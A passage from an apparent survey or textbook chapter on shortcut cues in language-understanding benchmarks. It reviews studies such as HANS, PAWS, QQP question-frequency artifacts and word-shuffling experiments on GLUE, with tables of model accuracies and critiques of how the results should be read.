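Large language models often do NLI from a prompt, without fine-tuning, but examples in the prompt can still lead them to rely on habits specific to SNLI and MNLI workers. In experiments by Elazar and colleagues, GPT-3 changed its answer for 92.9% of the swapped MNLI premises when given no examples, and for 62.0% when given three examples of each label. Its ordinary accuracy improved with the number of examples. GPT-3 may also have memorised parts of MNLI.

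In *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025) tested the November 2025 version of GPT-5.1 on sets of 3,000 MNLI examples with equal numbers of each label. In one set, every pair contained a speculative word such as "might". GPT-5.1 labelled 39.5% of these pairs "entailment" and 25.8% "neutral", whereas an unaffected model would give each label about a third of the time. Hypotheses much shorter than their premises produced almost the same skew. The effects are modest, and a general tendency to answer "neutral" less often could explain part of them. Sun and colleagues do not report how GPT-5.1's answers are distributed on MNLI as a whole.

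Cues lower accuracy more when they are combined. Sun and colleagues generated 6,000 examples from templates, each with five cues that favour entailment, including a speculative word, a short hypothesis and heavy word overlap. With extended reasoning on, GPT-5.1 got 57.1% right, Gemini 3 Flash 56.2% and Claude Opus 4.7 63.4%. With three cues per example, the same models scored between 82% and 88%.

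The five-cue result probably overstates the problem. In the neutral examples, the premise describes someone with a unisex name and a typically male job, and the hypothesis begins with "He". The official answer is "neutral" because the premise never gives the person's sex. Many careful readers would take "he" to mean the person just named and answer "entailment". A model that did so every time would lose a third of the marks even if no cue misled it.

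## Checking whether shared words give the answer away

Partial-input baselines miss any cue that depends on both sentences, and the most common such cue is the number of words the sentences share. People who restate a sentence usually reuse some of its words, so pairs with many words in common tend to be labeled entailment in MNLI, duplicate in QQP and equivalent in MRPC, and to have high similarity scores in STS-B. A model can earn points on all four tasks by counting shared words, without understanding either sentence.

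In *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) tested how well a classifier could label sentence pairs from counts alone, without seeing the words themselves. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on 15 numbers per pair. Ten of these describe the shared words, four the shared word sequences and one the difference in length. The study did not include STS-B, but it included SICK, which has similar human ratings of relatedness, and split those ratings into two classes.

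| Dataset | Majority baseline | Overlap and length only | LSTM that reads the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (matched) | 35.6 | 44.9 | 66.9 |
| QQP | 50.0 | 68.2 | 82.6 |
| MRPC | 66.5 | 73.9 | 70.6 |
| SICK relatedness | 50.3 | 70.2 | 70.2 |

Counting shared words beats the network that processes the full text on MRPC and matches it on SICK. An MRPC accuracy in the low 70s is therefore no evidence that a small model understands the sentences. Some of the accuracy from counting is legitimate, because sentences that share words are more likely to mean the same thing. But the datasets have few pairs that share most of their words and still differ in meaning, so a model loses little accuracy by ignoring everything except word overlap.

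A cruder check uses only the Jaccard similarity of the two sentences, which is the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. *SEA-NLI* ran this check on its own dataset, using two thresholds to label the most similar pairs "entailment", the middle ones "contradiction" and the least similar "neutral". This rule earned an F1 of 57.0 on the unfiltered data, 54.1 on the normal version and 39.7 on the hard version, where random guessing would score about 33. The dataset's claimed robustness to simple artifacts therefore doesn't extend to the normal version.

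### HANS: every word of the hypothesis is in the premise

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set for cases where word overlap points to the wrong answer. It targets three heuristics, or rules of thumb, that a model could pick up from MNLI. The broadest is lexical overlap. The subsequence heuristic is a special case of lexical overlap, and the constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic.

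| Heuristic | A premise entails... | Case where the rule works | Case where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis made up of its words | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" entails "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "The artist and the student called the judge" entails "The student called the judge" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" does not entail "The lawyer danced" |
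| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause in its grammatical structure | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" entails "The actor slept" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" does not entail "The actor slept" |

These rules usually give the right answer on the MNLI training examples where they apply. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training examples that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. For the constituent heuristic, they found 1,004 that support it and 58 that contradict it. Of the 261 examples that contradict the overlap heuristic, 133 have a negation in the premise that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these with a separate rule about negation and keep the overlap heuristic.

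HANS has ten templates for each of its three heuristics, five where the heuristic works and five where it fails. A program filled each template with 1,000 different sets of words, which makes 30,000 examples. Every noun can plausibly do what the verb describes, so a model can't find the answer from how likely the hypothesis sounds. The researchers also chose only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in each construction the templates use.

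"Right for the Wrong Reasons" trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. Decomposable attention (DA) matches words between the two sentences and ignores their order. ESIM reads the words of each sentence in order, SPINN receives each sentence's grammatical structure as a tree, and BERT is the pretrained network from the previous section. HANS has only two labels, so an answer of "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as "non-entailment".

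| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailed | Non-entailed: lexical overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 97–100 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98–100 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 93–96 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95–99 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

All four models answered "entailment" almost every time. BERT did best, but its few successes came from particular templates. It got 39% right where the premise joins two nouns with "and" ("The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" does not entail "The presidents saw the tourists") and 0% where the hypothesis swaps the premise's subject and object.

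Averaged over all six parts of HANS, BERT scores about 55% and the other three models score between 50% and 51%. A model that guessed at random would score about the same without using the overlap heuristic. HANS results therefore need to be split by label to show whether a model relies on it.

Most of BERT's 84% on MNLI must come from other cues or from real inference, because these heuristics apply to only 0.6% of the MNLI training set (2,158 plus 261 examples). HANS tests cases that are rare in MNLI, so a model can score high on MNLI and still fail on them completely. A high MNLI score is therefore not a reliable measure of general understanding.

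### PAWS: the same words with a different meaning

For paraphrase, the corresponding test set is PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling). "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" have exactly the same words but different meanings. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, found only about 1,000 pairs in QQP with identical words, and 80% of those are paraphrases, so a model trained on QQP sees few examples in which word order changes the meaning.

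They made new pairs by swapping words within a sentence:

1. A program tags each word with its part of speech and marks the names of people, places and organisations.
2. It keeps the sequence of tags as a template and refills each slot with a word or name of the same type from the same sentence. "Can a bad person become good?" becomes "Can a good person become bad?"
3. A language model scores the results, and the program keeps the best one if it is nearly as probable as the original sentence. About 3% of candidates pass this stage.
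4. People correct or reject the new sentences. Five raters then judge whether each pair is a paraphrase, and only pairs on which at least four agree go into the dataset.

Swapping words usually changes the meaning. Among the swapped pairs made from Wikipedia sentences, 88% were not paraphrases, so a model could score well on a dataset of only these pairs by guessing that sentences with the same words differ in meaning. The researchers therefore added pairs made by back-translation, in which software translated a sentence into German and back into English. They kept versions that used almost the same words, often in a new order. For example, "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" came back with "In 1953" at the front. About 95% of these pairs were paraphrases. Back-translation worked badly on Quora questions, so that part of PAWS uses only swapping, and 31% of its pairs are paraphrases,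 compared with 44% in the main Wikipedia part. PAWS contains 108,463 pairs in total.

The table gives accuracy on QQP and on the Quora part of PAWS, which has 677 test pairs. The bag-of-words model compares single words and two-word sequences.

| Model | QQP | PAWS, trained on QQP | PAWS, trained on QQP and PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| ESIM | 85.3 | 38.9 | 66.5 |
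| DA | 87.8 | 33.3 | 67.4 |
| DIIN | 89.2 | 32.8 | 83.8 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 |

A score of 33.5%, though below the 50% expected from random guessing, is roughly what a model would get by answering "paraphrase" every time, since 31% of the pairs are paraphrases. Always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 69%. ESIM and DA gained 28 and 34 points from training on the PAWS pairs but still did not exceed 69%. Only DIIN and BERT clearly learned to tell the pairs apart. DIIN has 590,000 parameters and BERT has more than 100 million, so a small model can do well on this test if it gets suitable training data and can compare words in context. The extra training did not lower BERT's accuracy on QQP.

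### Missing ability or missing examples

Critics can object that nobody writes sentences like those in HANS, and some are hard for people too, such as "The senators paid in the office danced". McCoy and colleagues asked crowd workers to label a sample and discarded more than half of the workers for failing simple control questions. The rest were 76% accurate, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study of the same population. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. But difficulty alone does not explain why the models' errors are nearly all on non-entailed pairs, because the crowd workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%).

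*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) makes a similar defence of its test, which uses nested clauses like those in its title. It acknowledges that deep nesting is rare in real text, but argues that even where people can still follow it, models fail in a different way, by relying on what is plausible. This is a good defence of the test as a measure of whether a model uses grammar, but a poor one of it as a measure of how often a product will go wrong, because a shortcut that fails only on sentences nobody writes does little harm. PAWS is less exposed to this objection, since people checked the swapped sentences and a search engine might receive both questions about flights.

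The second objection is that a model may fail only because its training data contained nothing similar. For BERT this is largely right. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new sentences from the HANS templates to the MNLI training data, an increase of about 8%, and BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS. ESIM did nearly as well. DA, which has no access to word order, still got only 26% of the non-entailed lexical overlap cases right, and its MNLI accuracy fell from 72.4% to 66.0%. Retraining like this is an easy way to test the objection. If the score stays low, as it did for DA on HANS and for the bag-of-words model on PAWS, the model probably lacks the ability.

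A rise in the score is harder to interpret, because the model may have memorised the templates. To check, McCoy and colleagues withheld six of the thirty templates at a time. BERT labelled every swap of subject and object correctly without training on any. But when it had trained only on non-entailed passives, it got every entailed passive wrong, and the reverse happened when it had trained only on entailed ones. It had evidently learned to give all passives the same label, regardless of meaning. They also tested BERT on a separate set of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another. The extra training raised its accuracy on the non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

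*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) got part of the improvement from MNLI itself. Its program prompts a language model to propose surface patterns, edits each pattern out of some examples without changing the label, and keeps the patterns whose removal shifts a model's predictions. For BERT and RoBERTa trained on MNLI, training on groups balanced for those patterns raised HANS accuracy by up to 12.6 percentage points. So MNLI contains some evidence against the heuristics, but ordinary training makes little use of it. A low score on non-entailed HANS pairs after MNLI training is therefore strong evidence that a model relies on word overlap, but weak evidence that it could not learn to do otherwise.

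### Scores of newer and larger models

Large language models do better on HANS than BERT did, but their scores depend heavily on the prompt. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested several models on 3,000 HANS pairs per heuristic, first with instructions alone and then with three MNLI examples in the prompt. The table averages the results over the three heuristics.

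| Model | Instructions only: entailed | Instructions only: non-entailed | Three examples: entailed | Three examples: non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.4 | 84.5 | 94.0 | 87.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.5 | 82.0 | 76.6 | 63.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 98.2 | 16.3 | 92.4 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 68.8 | 43.1 | 99.8 | 2.8 |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 79.1 | 27.3 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

With instructions only, GPT-4 got every non-entailed lexical overlap pair right. Most of its errors were on the subsequence pairs, where it scored 73.5%. Three ordinary MNLI examples made Llama 2 70B answer "entailment" almost every time. Mistral 7B, given no examples, had the opposite bias. It labeled many entailed pairs as non-entailed, so its 82% on the non-entailed pairs is not evidence that it handles grammar well.

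Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more prone to shortcuts. The Llama 2 results support this when the prompt contains examples, but without examples, the 70-billion-parameter version did better on non-entailed pairs than either smaller version. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) also found that size did not explain the differences between models. With eight MNLI examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 97% on entailed pairs and 64% on non-entailed pairs, from a sample of 600.

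The two studies found different effects from asking a model to reason step by step. In the three-example experiments of Yuan and colleagues, it raised GPT-3.5's score on non-entailed pairs from 24% to 51% but did not improve GPT-4's. Mueller and colleagues found that Llama 2 fell from 68% to 51% and an early GPT-3 model from 82% to 2%. One study's prompts contained explanations generated by GPT-4 and the other's contained handwritten ones, which may partly explain the difference. A prompt that improves MNLI scores can make HANS scores worse.

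Overall HANS accuracy can rank weak models in the wrong order. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports 51.6% for a model with 530 billion parameters and 54.8% for the far smaller GPT-2 when neither had examples in the prompt. With several examples, the large model rose to 73.2% and GPT-2 stayed at chance. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) measured 52.3% for Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google. Without a split by label, that score could come from relying on word overlap or from guessing.

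Prompted models have trailed fine-tuned ones on PAWS. *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reprints 2023 results for PAWS-X, a multilingual version. On the English pairs, GPT-4 scored 76.2% and GPT-3.5 scored 72.4%, while fine-tuned XLM-R Large, an older and much smaller model, scored 94.7%. The gap is probably due more to training on the task than to knowledge of English.

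None of these scores reflects how frontier models perform in late 2026. GPT-4 had already solved the simplest HANS cases, so HANS and PAWS are now most useful for studying small models.

### Repeated questions in QQP

QQP labels can also be predicted without the words, because many questions occur in several pairs and how often they recur predicts the label. Zhang, Bai and colleagues took three counts for each pair: how many times each of the two questions occurs in the dataset, and how many other questions are paired with both. A classifier given only these counts was right 79.6% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of each label. On the same test set, the overlap features reached 68.2% and a network given the text of the questions reached 82.6%. GLUE uses a different test set, so the exact figure will not carry over.

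Pairs of questions that both appear often in the data tend to be duplicates, while pairs of a frequent and a rare question tend not to be. This is probably because of how Quora assembled the data. Its first sample had too many duplicates, so the company added non-duplicates, partly from pairs of related questions. Zhang, Bai and colleagues suspect that many of the added questions occur only a few times.

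A model that reads one pair at a time can't count how often a question appears in the test set, but it can learn from the training set which questions recur. To test whether this happens, the researchers trained an LSTM on QQP and then paired each of 517,970 training questions with itself, so that every pair was a duplicate. The network recognised only 89.5% of these pairs, and it gave lower scores to questions that had occurred only once.

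Their remedy is to weight each pair in training and testing by

w = 1 / P(S = y | l)

where l stands for the three counts, y is the label, and S is the label that the people building the dataset were presumably looking for when they selected the pair. A pair whose label goes against its counts gets a large weight. With weighted testing, the classifier that sees only the counts fell from 79.6% to 54.4%, close to the weighted majority baseline of 51.6%. The ordinary LSTM dropped from 84.0% to 78.8%. An LSTM trained with the weights scored 82.9% on the ordinary test and 80.1% on the weighted one, so the ranking of the two networks depends on which test one trusts. The weighted network also did better on MRPC, by 56.8% to 51.9%, although both figures are below what always answering "equivalent" would earn.

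The weights average 1 but range from 0.51 to 4,953, so a few pairs can change a weighted score a lot, especially in a small test set. For a smaller version of QQP, a simpler option is to use each question in only one pair. All three counts are then the same for every pair, so they can't help predict the label.

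## Checking whether the tasks need word order

Researchers designed HANS and PAWS to include sentences in which word order decides the answer. Several groups tested whether GLUE's own tasks also depend on word order by shuffling the words in GLUE sentences and measuring how far models' scores fell. On most tasks, scores fell surprisingly little.

People have drawn three different conclusions from this, often without separating them:

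- The model ignores word order. This is a claim about one trained model, and the way to test it is to shuffle the input and see whether the answers change.
- The task does not require word order. This is a claim about a dataset, and it is true if a system that never receives the order can still score well.
- The model lacks syntax, meaning that it has no knowledge of grammatical structure. Testing this takes questions about grammar.

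A model can have learned syntax and still not use word order on a particular task, just as a person can tell from the word "thrilling" alone that a film review is favourable.

### Shuffling one sentence

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and another relative of BERT called ALBERT on six GLUE tasks with two labels. They then did the following for each model and task:

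1. Take the development examples in which the text to be shuffled is a single sentence of more than three words.
2. Keep only those that the model labels correctly.
3. Remove examples of the more common label at random until both labels are equally common.
4. Shuffle the words of one sentence and leave the rest of the input alone. In QNLI this is the question, in RTE the hypothesis, and in QQP and MRPC the first sentence.
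5. Test the model again.

Accuracy before shuffling is 100%, because of step 2. A model that recognised the shuffled sentence as nonsense would answer "not duplicate" or "not entailment" every time, and would be right on half of the balanced set. Pham and colleagues therefore define word-order sensitivity as

s = (100 − p) / (100 − b)

where p is the accuracy after shuffling and b is the accuracy of guessing, which is 50 for two balanced labels. A score of 0 means that shuffling changed no answers, and 1 means that accuracy fell to chance. For CoLA, p is 50.69, so s = 49.31 / 50 = 0.99. For QNLI, p is 89.42, so s = 10.58 / 50 = 0.21.

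The table gives averages over the three models and ten random shuffles. For the fourth column, the researchers shuffled chunks of three words instead of single words. For the last, they swapped only two nouns.

| Task | Accuracy, words shuffled | s | Accuracy, three-word chunks shuffled | Accuracy, two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 50.7 | 0.99 | 56.4 | 71.8 |
| RTE | 75.7 | 0.49 | 85.2 | 85.9 |
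| QQP | 83.2 | 0.34 | 89.0 | 86.9 |
| MRPC | 83.9 | 0.32 | 89.4 | 96.5 |
| SST-2 | 84.0 | 0.32 | 90.6 | 97.8 |
| QNLI | 89.4 | 0.21 | 95.3 | 94.3 |

STS-B has no classes to balance, so the researchers compared correlations. Shuffling lowered the Spearman correlation only from 89.67 to 87.80. The distribution of similarity scores barely changed, so the models had not simply given every shuffled pair a lower score.

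On CoLA, the drop to chance is the right response, because shuffling an acceptable sentence nearly always makes it unacceptable. The drop is also evidence against the claim that these models lack syntax. The CoLA and QNLI models started from the same pretrained networks, so those networks encode enough about word order to detect a jumbled sentence when the task requires it. But detecting a jumbled sentence is much easier than finding the single fault in a typical CoLA sentence.

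On the other five tasks, the models kept 76% to 89% of their correct answers. These figures slightly overstate how much the models ignore word order, because half of the examples in the sentence-pair tasks have a label, such as "not duplicate", that also suits nonsense. If every error came from the other half, the models would have kept a share of 1 − s of their "yes" answers, or 79% on QNLI, 66% on QQP and 51% on RTE. These shares are still far above the 0% expected from a model that rejects shuffled text.

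Swapping two nouns keeps a sentence fluent but changes its meaning. For example, "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" becomes "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" The high scores for these swaps on MRPC and QQP are good evidence that the models ignore word order on those tasks. The 97.8% score on SST-2 is much weaker evidence, because swapping two nouns rarely turns a positive review into a negative one.

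The sensitivity score is hard to interpret for weak models because step 2 keeps lucky guesses along with real successes. Suppose a model answers some examples reliably and guesses the rest, and shuffling makes it guess again. Half of the lucky answers then become wrong, and s comes to (1 − a) / a, where a is the model's ordinary accuracy, even if word order has no effect on its answers. The three models average about 70% on RTE, which would give 0.43, close to their actual score of 0.49. On QNLI, where they average 92%, the same calculation gives only 0.09, and for a small model with 60% accuracy it gives 0.67. Real models don't guess afresh each time, so these figures are somewhat too high, but the high RTE score may reflect unreliable answers as much as sensitivity to word order. The RTE sets were also small, with 144 examples for RoBERTa. For small language models, it is safer to report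 the drop in accuracy on the whole development set, where wrong answers that become right offset lucky ones that become wrong.

### What the models use instead

Pham and colleagues estimate that one word is enough to predict the label of at least 60% of the SST-2 development set. They based this on the 523 sentences that RoBERTa labelled correctly in each of five shuffled versions. In each sentence, they found the word that most supported the model's answer using LIME, a method that hides words and measures how the model's confidence changes. Of these words, 300 appeared in a list of positive and negative words. All 174 sentences whose top word was listed as positive had a positive label, and 119 of the 126 whose top word was listed as negative had a negative label.

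The 60% estimate is generous. They directly counted 293 of the set's 872 sentences, about a third, so the estimate seems to assume that words missing from the list work equally well. LIME also uses the model's correct answer to pick the word. If a review contains both "charming" and "dull", LIME will tend to pick the one that supports the model's answer, whereas someone with only the word list wouldn't know which to choose. The finding is good evidence about how RoBERTa classifies sentences, but weaker evidence that SST-2 can be solved one word at a time.

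On QNLI, the models match words between the question and the sentence. RoBERTa has 144 attention heads, small components that link words to one another. Pham and colleagues found 15 that connect similar words in the two texts, such as "manage" and "managed", regardless of their positions. Switching off those 15 cut accuracy on the balanced QNLI set from 100% to 75.5%, while switching off 15 random heads cut it only to 97.0%.

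### Other ways of shuffling

Random shuffling leaves some neighbouring words together, which might be enough for a model to solve the task. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, therefore reshuffled each text until no two words that were neighbours in the original were still side by side. RoBERTa gave the same answer as before on 79% of MNLI examples, 88% of QQP, 80% of MRPC and 85% of SST-2. Sorting the words alphabetically gave almost the same results, so surviving word pairs can't be the main reason the answers stayed the same. These changes all leave the spelling of each word intact. *Local Structure Matters Most* (2021) also changed the order of units smaller than words and found that GLUE performance correlates with how much of this local structure remains.

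Pham and colleagues did not test MNLI because it has three labels. *UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) did, shuffling both sentences of each pair in 100 different ways. When RoBERTa had labelled the original correctly, it gave the right label to 70.7% of the shuffled versions. With b at 33.3, the sensitivity is about 0.44. The paper's most quoted figure, that 98.7% of MNLI examples have at least one shuffle that gets the right label, means very little, because a model guessing among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries.

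When the words are shuffled, a strict bag-of-words model would keep 100% of its correct answers and never correct a wrong one. RoBERTa kept 70.7% of its correct answers, and the weaker InferSent kept 84.2%. So the stronger model is more sensitive to word order, and all the models tested are at least somewhat sensitive to it.

The paper concludes that current models do not "know syntax" in a fully humanlike way. Its shuffling results are weak evidence for this, because a model could produce them either by lacking grammatical knowledge or by not needing it for MNLI. The comparison with people also favours the model. Two experts labelled 58% and 38% of 200 shuffled pairs correctly, but the researchers had chosen only pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly.

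### Training on shuffled text

All of these models learned from normal text before they received shuffled sentences. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) instead pretrained RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia articles with the words of every sentence shuffled. They then fine-tuned it on GLUE and PAWS with the words in normal order. For comparison, they trained one version without information about word positions and fine-tuned another without any pretraining. The table gives development scores, with the Matthews correlation for CoLA and accuracy for the rest.

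| Task | Normal pretraining | Shuffled pretraining | No position information | No pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 92.5 | 89.1 | 77.6 | 62.2 |
| RTE | 73.6 | 68.5 | 54.8 | 53.0 |
| QQP | 91.3 | about 91 | 87.8 | 81.5 |
| SST-2 | 93.8 | 90.4 | 83.2 | 82.0 |
| MRPC | 89.1 | 86.1 | 72.8 | 70.3 |
| MNLI (matched) | 86.1 | 82.6 | 63.4 | 65.7 |
| CoLA | 52.5 | 31.1 | 2.4 | 8.1 |
| PAWS | 94.5 | 89.7 | 57.2 | 56.6 |

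Pretraining on sentences with shuffled words lowers scores by 3.3 points on average, excluding CoLA. Another model, pretrained on words drawn at random from the whole corpus, scored 18 points below the normal one. Most of the benefit of pretraining on GLUE therefore seems to come from learning which words occur together in a sentence. The loss from shuffling looks larger as a share of the gain from pretraining. On SST-2, pretraining adds 11.8 points and shuffling removes 3.3 of them, or 28%. Shuffling removes 25% of the gain on RTE and 11% on QNLI. The gap on CoLA is hard to interpret because scores vary so much between runs, by 21 points for the normal model.

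A model could still learn the word order it needs during fine-tuning, so these results don't show that the tasks can be solved without it. To check this, Sinha, Jia and colleagues also shuffled the fine-tuning data, then tested on normal sentences. Accuracy fell only slightly on QQP and QNLI, and models could still exceed 80% on MNLI, SST-2 and MRPC. Accuracy fell most on CoLA, RTE and PAWS. Gupta and colleagues found a similar result with a normally pretrained RoBERTa. After fine-tuning only on shuffled reviews, it reached 92.0% on SST-2, about two points below its usual score.

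This is the most direct evidence that QQP and QNLI barely require word order and that MNLI, SST-2 and MRPC require only a little. The same check is easy to run on a new version of GLUE. Developers can fine-tune one copy of a model on normal sentences and another on shuffled sentences, test both on normal sentences, and use the difference in scores to estimate how much word order contributes.

Pham and colleagues found that making a model more sensitive to word order improved its accuracy on GLUE tasks only slightly, if at all. They first trained RoBERTa to detect sentences in which two words had been swapped, then fine-tuned it as usual. Its sensitivity score rose from 0.38 to 0.72 on RTE and from 0.18 to 0.35 on QNLI. Its average accuracy rose by one point on RTE and about 0.1 points on QNLI, and fell by 0.3 points on SST-2.

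Sinha, Jia and colleagues tested whether shuffled pretraining keeps a model from learning syntax. They used minimal pairs and similar grammar tests, in which the model has to give the correct form of a word a higher probability than an incorrect one. On one set testing agreement between a verb and a distant subject, the normal model scored 91.2% and the shuffled one 59.0%, where chance is 50%. On another, the scores were 88.1% and 70.7%. A third set showed no clear difference. The shuffled model evidently learned much less grammar than the normal one but scores almost as well on most of GLUE. A high GLUE score is therefore poor evidence that a model learned syntax in pretraining.

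### Recovering the order from the words

Models might also cope with shuffled text by reconstructing the original order. For example, "throws", "rock", "the" and "Sam" make only one sensible sentence. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues, 2021) measures how often this works, using a program called IBIS. The program starts from a random order, then repeatedly cuts the sentence into pieces and rearranges them. It keeps a new order if the language model GPT-2 assigns it a higher probability, and stops when 128 attempts in a row bring no improvement.

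They fine-tuned BERT on normal GLUE data and tested it on development sentences in their original order, in a random order, and in the order that IBIS recovered from the unordered words. The table gives the average for tasks with two results.

| Task | Original order | Random order | Recovered order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 58.2 | 0.4 | 39.2 |
| SST-2 | 91.9 | 80.7 | 86.0 |
| MRPC | 85.8 | 77.5 | 83.6 |
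| QQP | 89.0 | 73.3 | 86.7 |
| STS-B | 88.2 | 82.1 | 87.7 |
| MNLI | 83.9 | 65.5 | 79.6 |
| QNLI | 90.7 | 74.8 | 86.4 |
| RTE | 64.8 | 56.5 | 64.8 |
| WNLI | 39.4 | 54.3 | 40.3 |
| **Average** | **76.9** | **62.8** | **72.7** |

The scores in the random column contradict the claim that the models ignore word order. BERT loses 16 points on QNLI, the task that looked least sensitive to word order in the tests by Pham and colleagues. One likely reason is that they shuffled only the question, while here both texts are shuffled. WNLI is the exception, with a higher score on shuffled text, probably because shuffling makes the memorised training sentences harder to recognise.

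The recovered column supports the claim that most of the tasks do not require word order in the input. Whitammer and colleagues conclude that trained models need word order but that it carries little information, because one can usually infer it from the words. In a separate test, GPT-2 picked the true order of seven consecutive words from all 5,040 possibilities 83% of the time.

IBIS can restore the order only because GPT-2 has learned a great deal about English word order. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a system without that knowledge could do the tasks, and this limit matters for small models. The method also fails on sentences with two sensible orders. For example, it turned a sentence in which Mao Zedong built on a thesis by Marx and Lenin into one in which they built on his. Three human raters judged that the recovered order had a similar or identical meaning to the original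 for more than half of the unpunctuated Wikipedia sentences under 20 words, but for far fewer of the longer ones. Whitammer and colleagues also warn against extending their results to languages other than English.

Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, used the same idea to explain which answers survive shuffling. They trained a model to restore shuffled sentences. It succeeded on 95% of sentences like "Sam throws the rock" but on only 51% of sentences like "Sam beats John", where both orders make sense. For each example that RoBERTa labelled correctly, they then measured how recoverable the order was:

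PMI(s; t) = log₂ [ q(s | t) / p(s) ]

Here p(s) is the probability that a language model assigns to the original sentence s, and q(s | t) is the probability that the restoring model assigns to s given the shuffled version t. A high value means that the original order can be inferred from the shuffled words.

On RTE, RoBERTa tended to keep its answer when the original word order was easy to recover, but its consistency was close to random when the order was hard to recover. On SST-2 and MRPC, how easy the order was to recover made almost no difference. This suggests that RoBERTa reconstructs something like the original sentence on RTE and does not use word order on SST-2 and MRPC. The evidence for an effect across all seven tasks in the study is less firm, since the 95% interval for the size of the effect just includes zero.

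Large language models still tolerate shuffled words to some extent. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the words in written solutions to competition math problems and had models extract the final answers. The models retained 62% to 90%, compared with at most 2.7% when random words replaced the originals. Finding an answer in a worked solution probably requires little word order, though, so the result is better evidence about the task than about whether the models know syntax.

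### Traces of order and harder tasks

A reply to the shuffled-pretraining study argues that its models had learned some word order after all. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) trained a simple classifier on the internal representations of two words from a normal sentence to predict which came first. With 2,000 training examples, it was right 81.5% of the time for the normal model, 66.0% for the shuffled one and 50.4% for the one without position information. They found three sources for these traces:

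- RoBERTa splits rare words into fragments. Sinha, Jia and colleagues shuffled whole words before this step, so the fragments of each word stayed together in the right order.
- In short sentences, some words land next to their original neighbours by accident.
- Sentence length is related to which words occur, so even fully shuffled text gives the model something to learn about position.

The shuffled models were thus exposed to a little local word order, so their GLUE scores don't show how well a model with no such exposure could do. The model without position information scores far below the others, but this doesn't prove that GLUE needs word order, because the lack of positions also makes pretraining less effective.

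Ravishankar and colleagues also tested the models on tasks outside GLUE, most of them from its successor SuperGLUE. The scores are accuracies, except for ReCoRD, which uses F1.

| Task | Normal pretraining | Shuffled pretraining | No position information |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (choosing a cause or effect) | 61.6 | 59.7 | 55.6 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
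| ReCoRD (reading comprehension) | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |
| WSC (resolving pronouns) | 73.5 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| WinoGrande (a larger set like WSC) | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |

Fine-tuning on normal text did not close these gaps. On WSC, the shuffled model did no better than the one without positions. The reason is clearest in sentences such as "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". To work out who "he" is, a reader has to know who explained the theory to whom, and in English that depends on word order. WNLI, the GLUE inference task in which order matters most, has sentences of this kind too, but the dataset's flaws make its scores useless for testing whether a model uses word order.

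WinoGrande and ReCoRD both show large gaps, and their creators filtered out examples with telltale cues. Ravishankar and colleagues take this as a sign that filtering forces models to rely at least partly on word order. The explanation is plausible, but these tasks also differ from GLUE in other ways, and nobody in this exchange compared filtered and unfiltered versions of the same task.

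## Choosing between a harder test and a simpler one

Most people who rebuilt GLUE in its first few years wanted a harder test, because the best models scored near the top of its scale about a year after its release. Developers of small models have the opposite problem, because their models often score near the bottom.

### The human baseline and the first models to pass it

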